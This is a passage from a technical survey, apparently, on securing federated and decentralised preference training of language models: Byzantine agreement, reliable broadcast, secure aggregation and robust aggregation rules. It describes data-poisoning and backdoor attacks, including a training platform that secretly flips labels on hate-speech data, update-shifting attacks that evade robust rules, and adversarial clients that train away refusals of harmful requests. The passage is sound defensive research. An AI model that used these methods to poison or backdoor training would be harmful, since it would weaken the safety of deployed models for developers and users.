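Lost messages can reverse a majority even when no label is false. Suppose that 100 clients compare two answers. Forty of them belong to a community where 90% prefer answer A, and 40% of the other 60 clients prefer it too, so A gets 60 of the 100 votes. If every message from the community is lost, A gets only 24 of the remaining 60 votes, and the model learns to prefer B. Poor mobile coverage or a deadline that favours faster connections could cause this without an attacker.

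Without a check for freshness, an attacker can resend honest votes so that they are counted more than once. If A has 45 votes and B has 55, resending eleven of the votes for A gives A a majority, even though every copy is an unaltered message from a genuine client.

*Equivocation* means sending different versions of a message to different recipients, and it defeats rules that work well when everyone has the same data. Suppose three nodes report a reward gap between two answers, and each takes the median of the three reports to limit the influence of an extreme one. The two honest nodes report 0.6 and −0.4. The dishonest node reports +1 to the first and −1 to the second. The first node computes a median of 0.6 and the second computes −0.4, so they train in opposite directions even though both followed the rule.

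### Signatures, hashes and signed lies

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a message. Changing any part of the message changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two messages with the same fingerprint. A client signs a message by combining the message's hash with a private key that only the client holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content.

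A signature lets recipients verify who sent a message and that its content hasn't been altered. It also prevents old messages from being replayed if the client includes a round number or counter in what it signs and recipients reject numbers they have already seen. But it doesn't guarantee delivery, and it doesn't prevent equivocation, because a dishonest node can sign conflicting messages and send them to different recipients.

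Signatures do make equivocation provable. Recipients who compare messages may find two for the same round that differ in content but are signed by the same node. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) points out that participants can pass such conflicting statements on as evidence. Without signatures, a participant could make up a report of what another node sent.

A dishonest label passes every check if it is correctly signed. If a client thinks the safe answer is better but signs a label in favour of the unsafe one, the signature is valid and the label arrives as the client wrote it. A key also identifies only whoever holds it, so signatures don't prevent a Sybil attack unless someone verifies identities at registration, and a thief can sign anything with a stolen key. When a node sends a sample answer, the signature identifies the node but doesn't show which model wrote the text.

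*A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) proposed using signatures and consensus protocols to protect data during collection and storage, and robust statistics at a later stage to limit the effect of deliberately misleading data. Hoang expected future work would need to combine the two approaches.

### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows when honest participants can agree on what a possibly dishonest sender told them. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. In decentralised training, the commander corresponds to a client that reports a preference, and the lieutenants to the nodes that use the report. If every client's report goes through a procedure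 that meets these two conditions, all honest nodes end up with the same list of reports.

With three generals and no signatures, a single traitor makes guaranteed agreement impossible. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because that is what the loyal commander ordered.

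Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has again heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He can't tell who is lying, so he must attack, as before. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

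The three nodes in the median example are in this position, so comparing unsigned reports would not have saved them.

The result extends to larger groups. If some method allowed $3m$ generals to cope with $m$ traitors, three generals could each simulate $m$ of them and so solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. Without signatures, coping with $m$ traitors therefore takes at least $3m+1$ participants, or four for one traitor and ten for three. Lamport and colleagues showed that requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower this number.

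With four generals, one exchange of reports is enough to handle one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then takes the majority of the three values. If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant has at least two correct copies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three values, so they make the same decision. More traitors require more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages rises steeply. The method can take more than 3,000 messages for one participant to report a single value to nine others when it allows for three traitors.

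Signatures remove the need for a two-thirds majority. Each lieutenant passes on the commander's signed order and can't invent a different one. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, both lieutenants receive both, know he is a traitor, and apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating. This works for any number of traitors $m$, given $m+1$ rounds of messages. *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) recounts Dolev and Strong's 1983 proof that agreement needs that many rounds even with signatures and prompt delivery.

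Both methods assume that messages between loyal generals arrive and that a recipient can detect when one is missing, which in practice requires a deadline. When a client misses the deadline, the recipient can't tell whether it refused to answer or had a flat battery. Generals who receive no message retreat by default. A federated server that instead carries on without the missing clients produces the lost majority described above.

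Agreement on the reports doesn't make them true. Lamport and colleagues say that a faulty input device may provide meaningless values, and that their algorithms guarantee only that everyone uses the same ones. To limit the harm, they rely on a robust rule such as a majority vote. They argue that a few traitors can change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. This is much less reassuring for preferences, because when honest clients are closely divided, a few false votes can make an unsafe answer win, which a developer could reasonably call a bad outcome.

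### How reliable broadcast stops equivocation

Deadlines fail in a network where a message can take arbitrarily long. In the 1980s, Bracha designed a protocol for such networks called *reliable broadcast*. It works with $n$ nodes, including the sender, of which up to $f$ are Byzantine, as long as $f$ is less than a third of $n$. *Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025) gives the steps and thresholds:

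1. The sender sends its message to all the nodes.
2. Each node sends everyone an ECHO of the version it received. An honest node does this only once.
3. A node that has collected more than $(n+f)/2$ matching ECHO messages sends everyone a READY message for that version. It also does so if it has collected $f+1$ matching READY messages.
4. A node accepts a version once it has $2f+1$ matching READY messages.

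Two versions can't both pass the ECHO stage. Each would need more than $(n+f)/2$ echoes, or more than $n+f$ in total. With only $n$ nodes, more than $f$ of them would have to echo both versions, so at least one honest node would have to echo twice, but honest nodes echo only once.

The READY stage ensures that if one honest node accepts a version, every other honest node eventually accepts it too. At least $f+1$ of the READY messages the first node counted came from honest nodes, which sent the same message to everyone. The other honest nodes eventually receive these messages, send their own READY messages and accept the same version.

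With four nodes, a version of a message needs three echoes before nodes can accept it. Suppose a dishonest sender reports a reward gap of +1 to two nodes and −1 to the third. The +1 report can get three echoes if the sender adds its own, but the −1 report can get at most two, so the honest nodes will either all accept +1 or all accept nothing. According to *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024), the protocol limits a Byzantine sender to sending everyone the same message or sending nothing.

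This protection requires nodes to send a lot of data when messages are large. Bracha's protocol transmits an amount of data proportional to $n^2|m|$, where $|m|$ is the size of the message, according to *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026). For 100 nodes and a 35 MB LoRA adapter, that is roughly 350 GB for a single sender. The nodes could instead run the protocol on the adapter's hash and send the adapter only once to each recipient. A dishonest sender could then withhold the adapter from some recipients, but could not make them accept a different one. The number of messages would still be high, because any deterministic protocol needs on the order of $n^2$ messages in the worst case.

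In DPO, every client also needs the same reference policy, because ideal training multiplies that policy's odds by a factor that depends on the comparisons. If a server sends one client a reference policy with ten times the odds of an unsafe answer, the ideal result of that client's training also has ten times the odds, even if its comparisons match everyone else's.

Drift between reference policies does similar damage even when every party is honest. In a very small trial by Jiang and colleagues, federated DPO made almost no progress without synchronised references, and its loss stayed at about 0.68 to 0.70. When the server sent all clients a new common reference every four rounds, the loss fell to about 0.62. If a server deliberately sent clients different references, they could detect it by comparing hashes, but they would need a channel the server doesn't control.

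### A dishonest coordinator

Comparing hashes doesn't reveal a coordinator that tampers with the data after receiving it. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) demonstrates this attack. A user sends comparisons to a training platform to reduce hate speech. The platform uses a hidden classifier to find the comparisons related to hate speech, then swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some or all of them. It trains a reward model on the altered data and uses that model to train the user's language model. If a user's data is unrelated to the attacker's target, the platform works normally.

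Entezami and Naseh targeted a quarter of their dataset, 1,548 of 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They trained reward models from two small language models and measured how often each reward model ranked test answers correctly.

| Targeted labels swapped | Share of all labels | DistilBERT accuracy, % | GPT-2 accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.74 | 66.65 |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.66 | 65.61 |
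| 50% | 12.5% | 62.67 | 66.00 |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.90 | 63.01 |
| 100% | 25% | 59.08 | 63.36 |

Accuracy fell by less than seven points even when the platform swapped every targeted label. The GPT-2 reward model did slightly better with 50% of the targeted labels swapped than with 25%, so differences of about half a point may be noise. As with RankPoison, a user who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the smaller attacks.

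Entezami and Naseh used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2 with 117 million to 762 million parameters, then scored the answers with a clean reward model. Scores tended to be lower after an attack, and they report a significant change even with 25% of the targeted labels swapped. But they show these results only as plotted distributions, and the pattern differed between models. The clean reward models ranked only about two thirds of test pairs correctly, so their scores are a weak measure of how harmful the answers had become. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that a large human evaluation would be more reliable.

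The experiment had one user and one central platform, but the server in FedBis would have a similar opportunity, since it could swap any label the selector produces without altering any client's messages. To rule this out, clients would need evidence about the server's computation. Besides logs, Jiang and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

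### Hiding updates from the server

A server can also misuse what it receives. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a server can start from random data and adjust it until it produces the gradient a client sent. The result can closely resemble the client's private training data. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates.

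The usual method hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out. Suppose that three clients have updates of 2, 5 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret mask, which one client adds and the other subtracts. If the masks are 7 for clients 1 and 2, 4 for clients 1 and 3, and −3 for clients 2 and 3, the clients send:

$$2+7+4=13, \qquad 5-7-3=-5, \qquad -1-4+3=-2$$

The sum is 6, the same as the sum of the original updates. In practice, clients convert their updates to integers and do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a masked value looks random. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) uses $2^{32}$ as the modulus.

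If a client drops out before sending its update, its pairwise masks no longer cancel. The remaining clients therefore hold shares of the secrets needed to reconstruct them. Each client also adds a private mask, which protects its update if it arrives after the server has reconstructed the pairwise masks. For each client, the server should obtain either the pairwise masks, if the client dropped out, or the private mask, if it stayed, but never both.

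A dishonest server could get both by telling some clients that client 1 had dropped out and others that it had stayed. This is equivocation again, and here it threatens privacy. In Google's original protocol, as *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes it, the clients sign the list of remaining clients before anyone reveals a mask. The protocol takes five rounds of communication. With $N$ clients, it can tolerate $D$ dropouts and $T$ clients that collude to expose others, provided that $N - D > T$. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), reconstructing the masks is a major obstacle to using the method with many clients.

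Hiding individual updates from the server also makes attacks harder to detect. If client 1 sends an update of 2,000 instead of 2, the server sees only a total of 2,004 and can't tell which client inflated it. A robust rule such as the median doesn't help, because it needs the individual values. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that robust methods usually assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. The server could test the combined model, but *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the server may have no suitable test data.

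*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who try to expose individual updates, attackers who falsify the sum, and attackers who send well-formed updates that sabotage the model. Secure aggregation protects against exposure, and verifiable versions also protect the sum, but a correctly computed sum can still include a poisoned update.

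### Checking updates without seeing them

In principle, clients could use cryptography to compute a median or search for outliers without revealing their updates. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) considered this too demanding to be practical and instead limited the size of each update. Each client sends a *commitment*, which hides the numbers in its update but still lets the server add them to those of other clients, and a *range proof*, a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden numbers stay within the limit. The server can therefore reject an oversized update without seeing it.

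In one image recognition task with 30 clients per round, a single attacker made the model read the digit 7 as a 1 by multiplying its update by 30 in one round. In another, with 40 clients per round, an attacker made the model classify green cars as birds by multiplying its update by 100. Size limits on updates stopped both attacks, even when the attacker adapted to the limit. They also stopped an attacker that took part in every round, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

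Limits on update size were much less effective against backdoors aimed at rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style, because few honest clients have examples that would counteract them. A rare trigger phrase in preference data would probably be hard to counteract for the same reason. A size limit also wouldn't stop a client that swaps its labels and then trains normally, because its update doesn't have to be larger than an honest one.

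*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) states that the size of a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while the time needed to make or check it grows in direct proportion to that number. By that rule, a proof for an adapter with 168 million parameters would be only about 1.4 times as large as one for a model with a million, but it would take 168 times as long to make. The server would also have to check a proof from every client, although Lycklama and colleagues reduce this work by checking proofs in batches and needing fewer of them.

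Adding checks can also invalidate the privacy guarantee. *Armadillo* (2025), which describes a single-server protocol that combines secure aggregation with checks on updates and withstands a fixed fraction of adversarial clients, warns that some earlier protocols have no security proof once their own checks are included. It also notes that in a protocol with many rounds, waiting for clients may take longer than the computation. Yue and colleagues studied a different setting, in which a malicious client tries to reconstruct other clients' images, and found that some standard defences improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15% compared with using none.

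Another approach divides the clients into groups and reveals only each group's total. *DSFL* (2025) proposes this with two servers. Splitting the work between servers can make secure computation more efficient, but it generally requires that the servers don't collude, which Lycklama and colleagues consider hard to ensure in practice.

Grouping gives up some privacy and some resistance to attack. Suppose a server divides 100 clients into ten groups of ten and takes the median of the group averages. Each update is hidden among ten instead of a hundred. Five attackers in different groups can corrupt half of the averages, but it would take fifty to corrupt half of the individual updates. Larger groups hide each client better, but fewer attackers are then needed to corrupt half of the averages.

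## Robust aggregation of model updates

If a server can see individual updates, it can use *robust aggregation*, which replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a bounded number of false updates can move the result. The main rules are simple and come with proofs, but the proofs rest on assumptions that may not hold when clients train a language model on their preferences.

### Why one client can control an average

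Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single adversarial client can make any weighted average equal whatever it likes. Suppose the server computes $F = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ from $n$ updates, and no weight $\lambda_i$ is zero. To make the result equal a target $U$, client $n$ sends

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i x_i\Big)$$

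The honest contributions cancel, leaving $U$. If four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, a fifth can make the plain average −1 by sending −9.2.

An adversarial client must know the other updates to move the average exactly to its target, and the proof assumes that it does. Without that knowledge, it can still dominate the average by sending a very large update. Changing the weights doesn't prevent this, so the result applies to both FedAvg and the averaging step in gossip.

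### Four robust rules

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the updates, each a list of $d$ numbers, and let $f$ be the number of adversarial clients.

The *coordinate-wise median* treats each parameter separately and takes the middle of the clients' values for it:

$$g_k = \text{median}\{x_{1,k}, \dots, x_{n,k}\}$$

As long as fewer than half of the clients are adversarial, every number in the result lies between two honest values.

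The *trimmed mean* also works parameter by parameter. It discards the largest and smallest values, a share $b$ of the total at each end, and averages the remaining set $U_k$:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2b)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x, \qquad 0 \le b < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The share $b$ must be at least as large as the share of adversarial clients, so the server has to estimate that share in advance. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

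The *geometric median* treats each update as a single point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$v = \arg\min_{u} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u - x_i \rVert$$

No formula gives the geometric median exactly, so the server starts with a guess and improves it step by step. *FedSECA* (2024) describes each step as a weighted average in which an update's weight is one divided by its distance from the current guess, so distant updates have little influence. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) reports that the method withstands corruption in up to half of the devices but requires three times as much communication as a plain average. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are adversarial.

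The geometric median can also be computed with secure aggregation, because every step of the computation is an average. But each client must then compute its own weight, and an adversarial client could report a false one unless the protocol checks it.

*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's update and discards the rest. The server gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N_i$, and selects the update with the lowest score:

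$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Scoring each update by its total squared distance to all the others would be simpler, but two colluding clients could defeat it. Suppose the honest clients again send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends −50 to pull the average far from the honest updates, and the other sends −9.16, which is the average of all six. The average has the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so the server would pick −9.16. Krum leaves the most distant updates out of each score, so the −50 no longer helps the attackers.

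| Rule | What the server must estimate | Adversaries it tolerates | Limit with 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Nothing | None | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Nothing | Fewer than half | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | Share of adversaries | Up to the trimmed share $b$ | 4 |
| Geometric median | Nothing | Fewer than half | 4 |
| Krum | Number of adversaries | $2f + 2 < n$ | 3 |

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) alters Krum slightly so that it counts more neighbours and tolerates any number of adversarial clients below half the total. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of picking one. Researchers are still working on its theory, as in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

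In their basic form, all four rules count each client equally. In the Reddit summarisation data used to test FedBis, the rater with 12,985 comparisons would have the same weight as the rater with one. Clients then gain nothing by exaggerating how much data they hold, but Sybil attacks become more effective.

### One round with a false update

Suppose the four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an adversarial client sends −5.

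| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | −0.16 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 |
| Krum, $f=1$ | 1.0 or 1.1 |

The average is negative, so it would move the model in the opposite direction from the one all the honest clients wanted. The geometric median equals the ordinary median here because each update is a single number. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 both score 0.05, and −5 scores 70.81. Blanchard and colleagues break ties by choosing the client with the lowest identifier.

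The honest average is 1.05, so the median is still 0.05 too low. This error will persist in every round if the attacker keeps sending very low values and the honest clients' spread stays the same. Training stops when the median reaches zero, but the honest clients' average update is then still 0.05, so the model stops short of where their updates alone would have taken it.

Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues showed that, for losses with a single well-defined minimum, no method can achieve an error below the order of

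$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the adversarial share of the clients and $m$ is the number of examples each client holds. If 10% of 100 clients are adversarial and each client has 100 examples, both terms are 0.01. Raising the number of clients to 10,000 cuts the second term to 0.001 but leaves the first unchanged. Recruiting more clients therefore doesn't remove the attackers' influence if their share stays the same, although more data per client reduces it.

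### The assumptions behind the rules

The case for using these rules has four premises:

1. Adversaries are a minority of the clients in every round.
2. Honest updates lie close together.
3. Harmful updates lie far from the honest ones.
4. The distance between two models' parameters reflects the difference in their behaviour.

If all four premises hold, a server can stay close to the majority of the updates and get a model that behaves roughly as the honest clients intended, but any one premise can fail while the others hold.

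### Adversaries can win a round by chance

The random sample of clients in a round can have an adversarial majority even when the whole population doesn't. Suppose 3 of 10 clients are adversarial and the server picks 3 per round. The chance that at least two of the three are adversarial is

$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{7}{1} + \binom{3}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{22}{120} \approx 18.3\%$$

If two attackers send the same update in a round with one honest client, they can set the median to any value. Over ten rounds, the chance that attackers form a majority at least once is about 87%.

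Larger samples reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. If 30 of 100 clients are adversarial and the server samples 30 each round, attackers make up at least half of the sample in only 0.5% of rounds. Over 500 rounds, the length of the FedBis experiments, that is still two or three rounds on average.

The FedBis samples were much smaller. If 10 of the 53 summary raters had been adversarial and the server had picked five at a time, adversaries would have had a majority in 4.1% of rounds, or about 20 rounds out of 500. Krum tolerates only one adversary among five clients, so its guarantee would have failed in 23% of rounds.

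### How close honest updates must be

The median of client updates can point in the wrong direction even when attackers are a minority. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The attack works because the honest clients differ from one another by more than their average update.

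*Fixing by Mixing* makes this dependence explicit for the altered version of Krum. Let $S$ be the set of honest clients and $\bar{x}$ their average update. The result $F$ satisfies

$$\lVert F - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \le \kappa\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2, \qquad \kappa = 6\Big(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)$$

The sum measures the honest clients' spread. With ten clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 for one adversary and 18 for four. With four adversaries, the bound allows the result to differ from the honest average by up to about 4.2 times the typical honest deviation.

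The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues give for the original Krum requires an even smaller spread. With ten adversaries among 100 clients, honest updates must deviate from the true gradient by less than about 5% of its length. If the deviations come only from small random samples of data, clients can reduce them by using more examples for each update, but bringing a deviation as large as the gradient down to this limit would take about 430 times as many examples. More data does not remove real disagreement about which answers are better. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists differences between clients' data among the conditions that weaken robust aggregation.

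### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

Yin and colleagues warned in 2018 that false updates of moderate size can do significant harm and are hard to detect.

Suppose the adversarial client in the example sends 0.9 instead of −5. The median and the trimmed mean are still 1.0, so the attacker does the same damage without sending an outlier. Krum now selects 0.9, because the two updates at 0.9 are each other's nearest neighbours and share the lowest score, 0.01. Its error grows from 0.05 to 0.15.

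A malicious update is harder to detect when it has many parameters. An attacker can shift every parameter by less than honest clients normally differ, so that no single value looks unusual. Honest clients' random deviations largely cancel, but the attacker's shifts all push towards the same goal. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) states that, without stronger assumptions about honest updates, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean exceeds the best achievable error by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For an adapter with 168 million parameters, that factor is about 13,000.

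*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known attack of this kind. The attackers take typical honest updates and shift them slightly against the direction the honest clients are moving. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on a model that sorts colour photographs into ten classes, trained by 20 clients. It compared the older rules with its own method, also called EnCAgg, and with FLTrust, in which the server computes its own update from a small trusted dataset and favours clients whose updates point in a similar direction.

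| Accuracy, % | No attack | Up to 10% adversarial | Up to 60% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.03 | 37.07 | 16.84 |
| Median | 62.13 | 31.89 | 16.46 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.19 | 36.19 | 16.65 |
| Krum | 73.46 | 73.25 | 17.16 |
| FLTrust | 80.56 | 56.48 | 20.19 |
| EnCAgg | 81.57 | 81.01 | 80.69 |

With two attackers among 20 clients, the median and the trimmed mean performed slightly worse than a plain average. Krum resisted this attack, but without any attackers it lowered accuracy by almost nine points, and the median lowered it by twenty. The older rules collapsed when 60% of clients were attackers, as expected, because none of them is guaranteed to work against a majority.

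Zhang and colleagues also trained a news recommender with 50 clients. This task is closer to preference learning, because the model learns to rank articles from users' past choices. On their main measure, a random ranking scores 50%. Without attackers, plain averaging scored 65.20%, the trimmed mean 61.30%, the median 54.05% and Krum 52.91%. The median and Krum therefore lost most of the improvement over a random ranking that plain averaging achieved.

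Attackers don't need to cooperate. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each compromised client works alone and sees only its own data and the shared model. The client computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction. It judges how large a shift would pass as normal from how much the shared model has changed between rounds. Defences that search for groups of suspiciously similar updates may miss such clients.

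Mouri and colleagues tested the attack with 20% of the clients compromised. These are the results for the stronger of its two versions on the same set of photographs:

| Rule | Accuracy without attack, % | Points lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.54 | 76.54 |
| Median | 82.38 | 26.12 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.40 | 51.22 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.56 | 21.93 |
| FLTrust | 80.20 | 8.77 |

FedAvg's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. The robust rules limited the damage but still lost 22 to 51 points, which would make most models useless. Mouri and colleagues found that only FLTrust was consistently effective across their six datasets. They recommend it when the server can collect trusted data, and otherwise Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are adversarial.

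The two studies report different results for FLTrust on these photographs against the 2019 attack. Mouri and colleagues measured a loss of about 9 points with 20% of clients adversarial, while Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 24 points with at most 10% adversarial. The two teams used different neural networks and training settings, and FLTrust is also sensitive to the choice of trusted data. When Mouri and colleagues made the trusted examples less representative of the clients' data in a shopping dataset, accuracy fell from 73.91% to 61.9%.

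### Momentum as a reply

Clients can leave attackers less room to hide by making their own updates less noisy. With *client momentum*, each client sends a running average $m_i$ of its gradients instead of its latest gradient $g_i$:

$$m_i^{t} = \mu\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\mu)\, g_i^{t}$$

Random errors from different rounds partly cancel. If the errors are independent and the model changes slowly, momentum eventually multiplies their typical size by $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/(1+\mu)}$. With $\mu = 0.9$, this factor is 0.23, so a typical random error of 0.05 would shrink to about 0.01. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) combines momentum with robust rules, including a version of Multi-Krum that tolerates any number of adversaries below half.

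Momentum doesn't reduce lasting differences between clients. If one client's users always prefer blunter answers, its gradients differ from the others' in the same direction every round, and a running average preserves the difference. Momentum also works better when clients take part often. If a server picks five of 53 clients per round, each client takes part about once every eleven rounds, and by then the model has changed since the older gradients in the client's average were computed.

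### When distance doesn't reflect behaviour

All four rules look only at numbers in the updates, and those numbers can be a poor guide to what a model does. LoRA gives a simple example, because only the product of the matrices $B$ and $A$ changes the model. Doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the product unchanged:

$$(2B)\big(\tfrac{1}{2}A\big) = BA$$

Two clients could therefore send updates that are far apart but produce identical models. Clients that start each round from the same adapter are unlikely to drift that far apart by accident, but a server that compares $A$ and $B$ separately may still be measuring differences that don't affect the model.

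The opposite error, accepting a harmful update because it looks ordinary, is more dangerous. If a model is almost undecided between a safe and an unsafe answer, a tiny change in its parameters can switch its choice. A backdoor can also leave nearly all of a model's behaviour unchanged, so the update that plants it doesn't have to look unusual. The next section describes how robust rules have failed to screen out harmful updates in federated training on refusals of harmful requests.

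### Defences that rely on trusted data or clients

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how each client's model behaves instead of comparing parameters. The server copies a few clean, labelled examples many times and gives them to every client to add to its training data. An honest client's model should be very confident about these examples, while most attacks reduce that confidence.

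To distinguish honest clients from malicious ones, the server trains 100 simulated clients before the real training starts, some honest and some using known attacks. It measures how far each resulting model's confidence scores differ from those of an honest reference model, and trains a classifier on these measurements. The classifier then excludes suspicious clients in every round.

FedGuard reached 92.93% accuracy on handwritten digits when 90% of 30 clients were adversarial, seven kinds of attack ran at once and the clients held very different data. Under attack, the median reached 64.04% and FLTrust 27.42%, while FedAvg reached 97.28% without attackers. FLTrust was at a disadvantage because its trusted dataset was only as large as FedGuard's, at 0.01% of the data, or about seven images. On traffic signs, an older method that rejects updates that perform badly on clean data scored 86.66%,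 almost as high as FedGuard's 87.27%.

FedGuard can work without an honest majority of clients, but it needs a trusted server, clean examples and advance knowledge of the attacks. Jiang, Shen and colleagues report no test against a kind of attack that the server had not simulated. A client might also train honestly on the server's examples and plant a backdoor that affects only other inputs. FedGuard excluded every backdoored model in a small test with eight clients, but the clients that sent those models had altered half of their own data, far more than a careful attacker might need.

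EnCAgg relies on at least two clients known to be honest, instead of on trusted data. The server projects each update onto the two directions in which the updates vary most, then groups the resulting points by density. The distance between two trusted clients determines how close points must be to belong to the same group. The server keeps the group that contains the trusted clients or lies nearest to them, and a second step tries to recover honest updates that fell just outside it. The server then averages the selected updates without weighting them by data size.

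This worked well in the photograph test above with up to 60% of the clients adversarial. On news recommendation, the score fell only from 65.25% with 5% adversarial clients to 62.34% with 80%. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the method. It kept its updates close to honest ones in the two directions the server examined and changed them in others. Against this attacker, accuracy was 97.51% with 10% adversarial clients and 94.67% with 60%.

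These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the trusted clients alone. A server that knows which clients are honest could average only their updates, but Zhang and colleagues did not include this among the seven methods they compared with EnCAgg. They expect malicious updates to resemble one another more than honest ones do, but they didn't test EnCAgg against the uncoordinated attack from XFED.

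Neither defence has been shown to work on a language model that writes text. The FedGuard experiments used only image classifiers. The EnCAgg experiments used image classifiers and the news recommender, which reads text but doesn't write it. The XFED attack experiments used images, shopping records and motion-sensor data, but no language models.

Using these defences in preference training would also make it harder to decide what to trust. FedGuard measures a model's confidence in the correct label of an image, whereas a comparison between two answers may have no label that everyone accepts as correct. If the server's operator chooses the trusted comparisons, honest clients who disagree with the operator could look like attackers. EnCAgg has a similar problem if its trusted clients share the same tastes, because clients with other tastes may fall outside their group.

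## Whether refusal of harmful requests survives federated training

A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb has learned to prefer refusing that prompt over answering it. Several groups have tested whether adversarial clients can remove this preference during federated training and whether a server can stop them. Nearly all the groups used *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate one written answer for each prompt. These examples are not preference pairs, because they contain no rejected answer, but the experiments are still closer to preference learning than the image tests in the previous section because they measure what a language model will write.

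### The attack of 2024

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, presented the first attack of this kind. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each. Seven honest clients held conversations between real users and chatbots from the LMSYS-Chat or WildChat dataset. Three adversarial clients held harmful requests with compliant answers. These came either from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, or from another language model told to ignore the consequences.

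Training started from Llama2-7B before any safety training, so the model could learn to refuse only from the clients' conversations. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients, and each trained a LoRA adapter for ten steps. The adversarial clients followed the protocol exactly, training on bad data and sending the result unaltered.

Ye and colleagues then gave the finished model harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench. MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, produced these scores:

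| Safe answers, % | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails attack | LMSYS-Chat, generated attack | WildChat, BeaverTails attack | WildChat, generated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attackers | 66.15 | 66.15 | 43.27 | 43.27 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 11.35 | 12.31 | 5.78 |
| Median | 23.85 | 13.65 | 10.58 | 10.19 |
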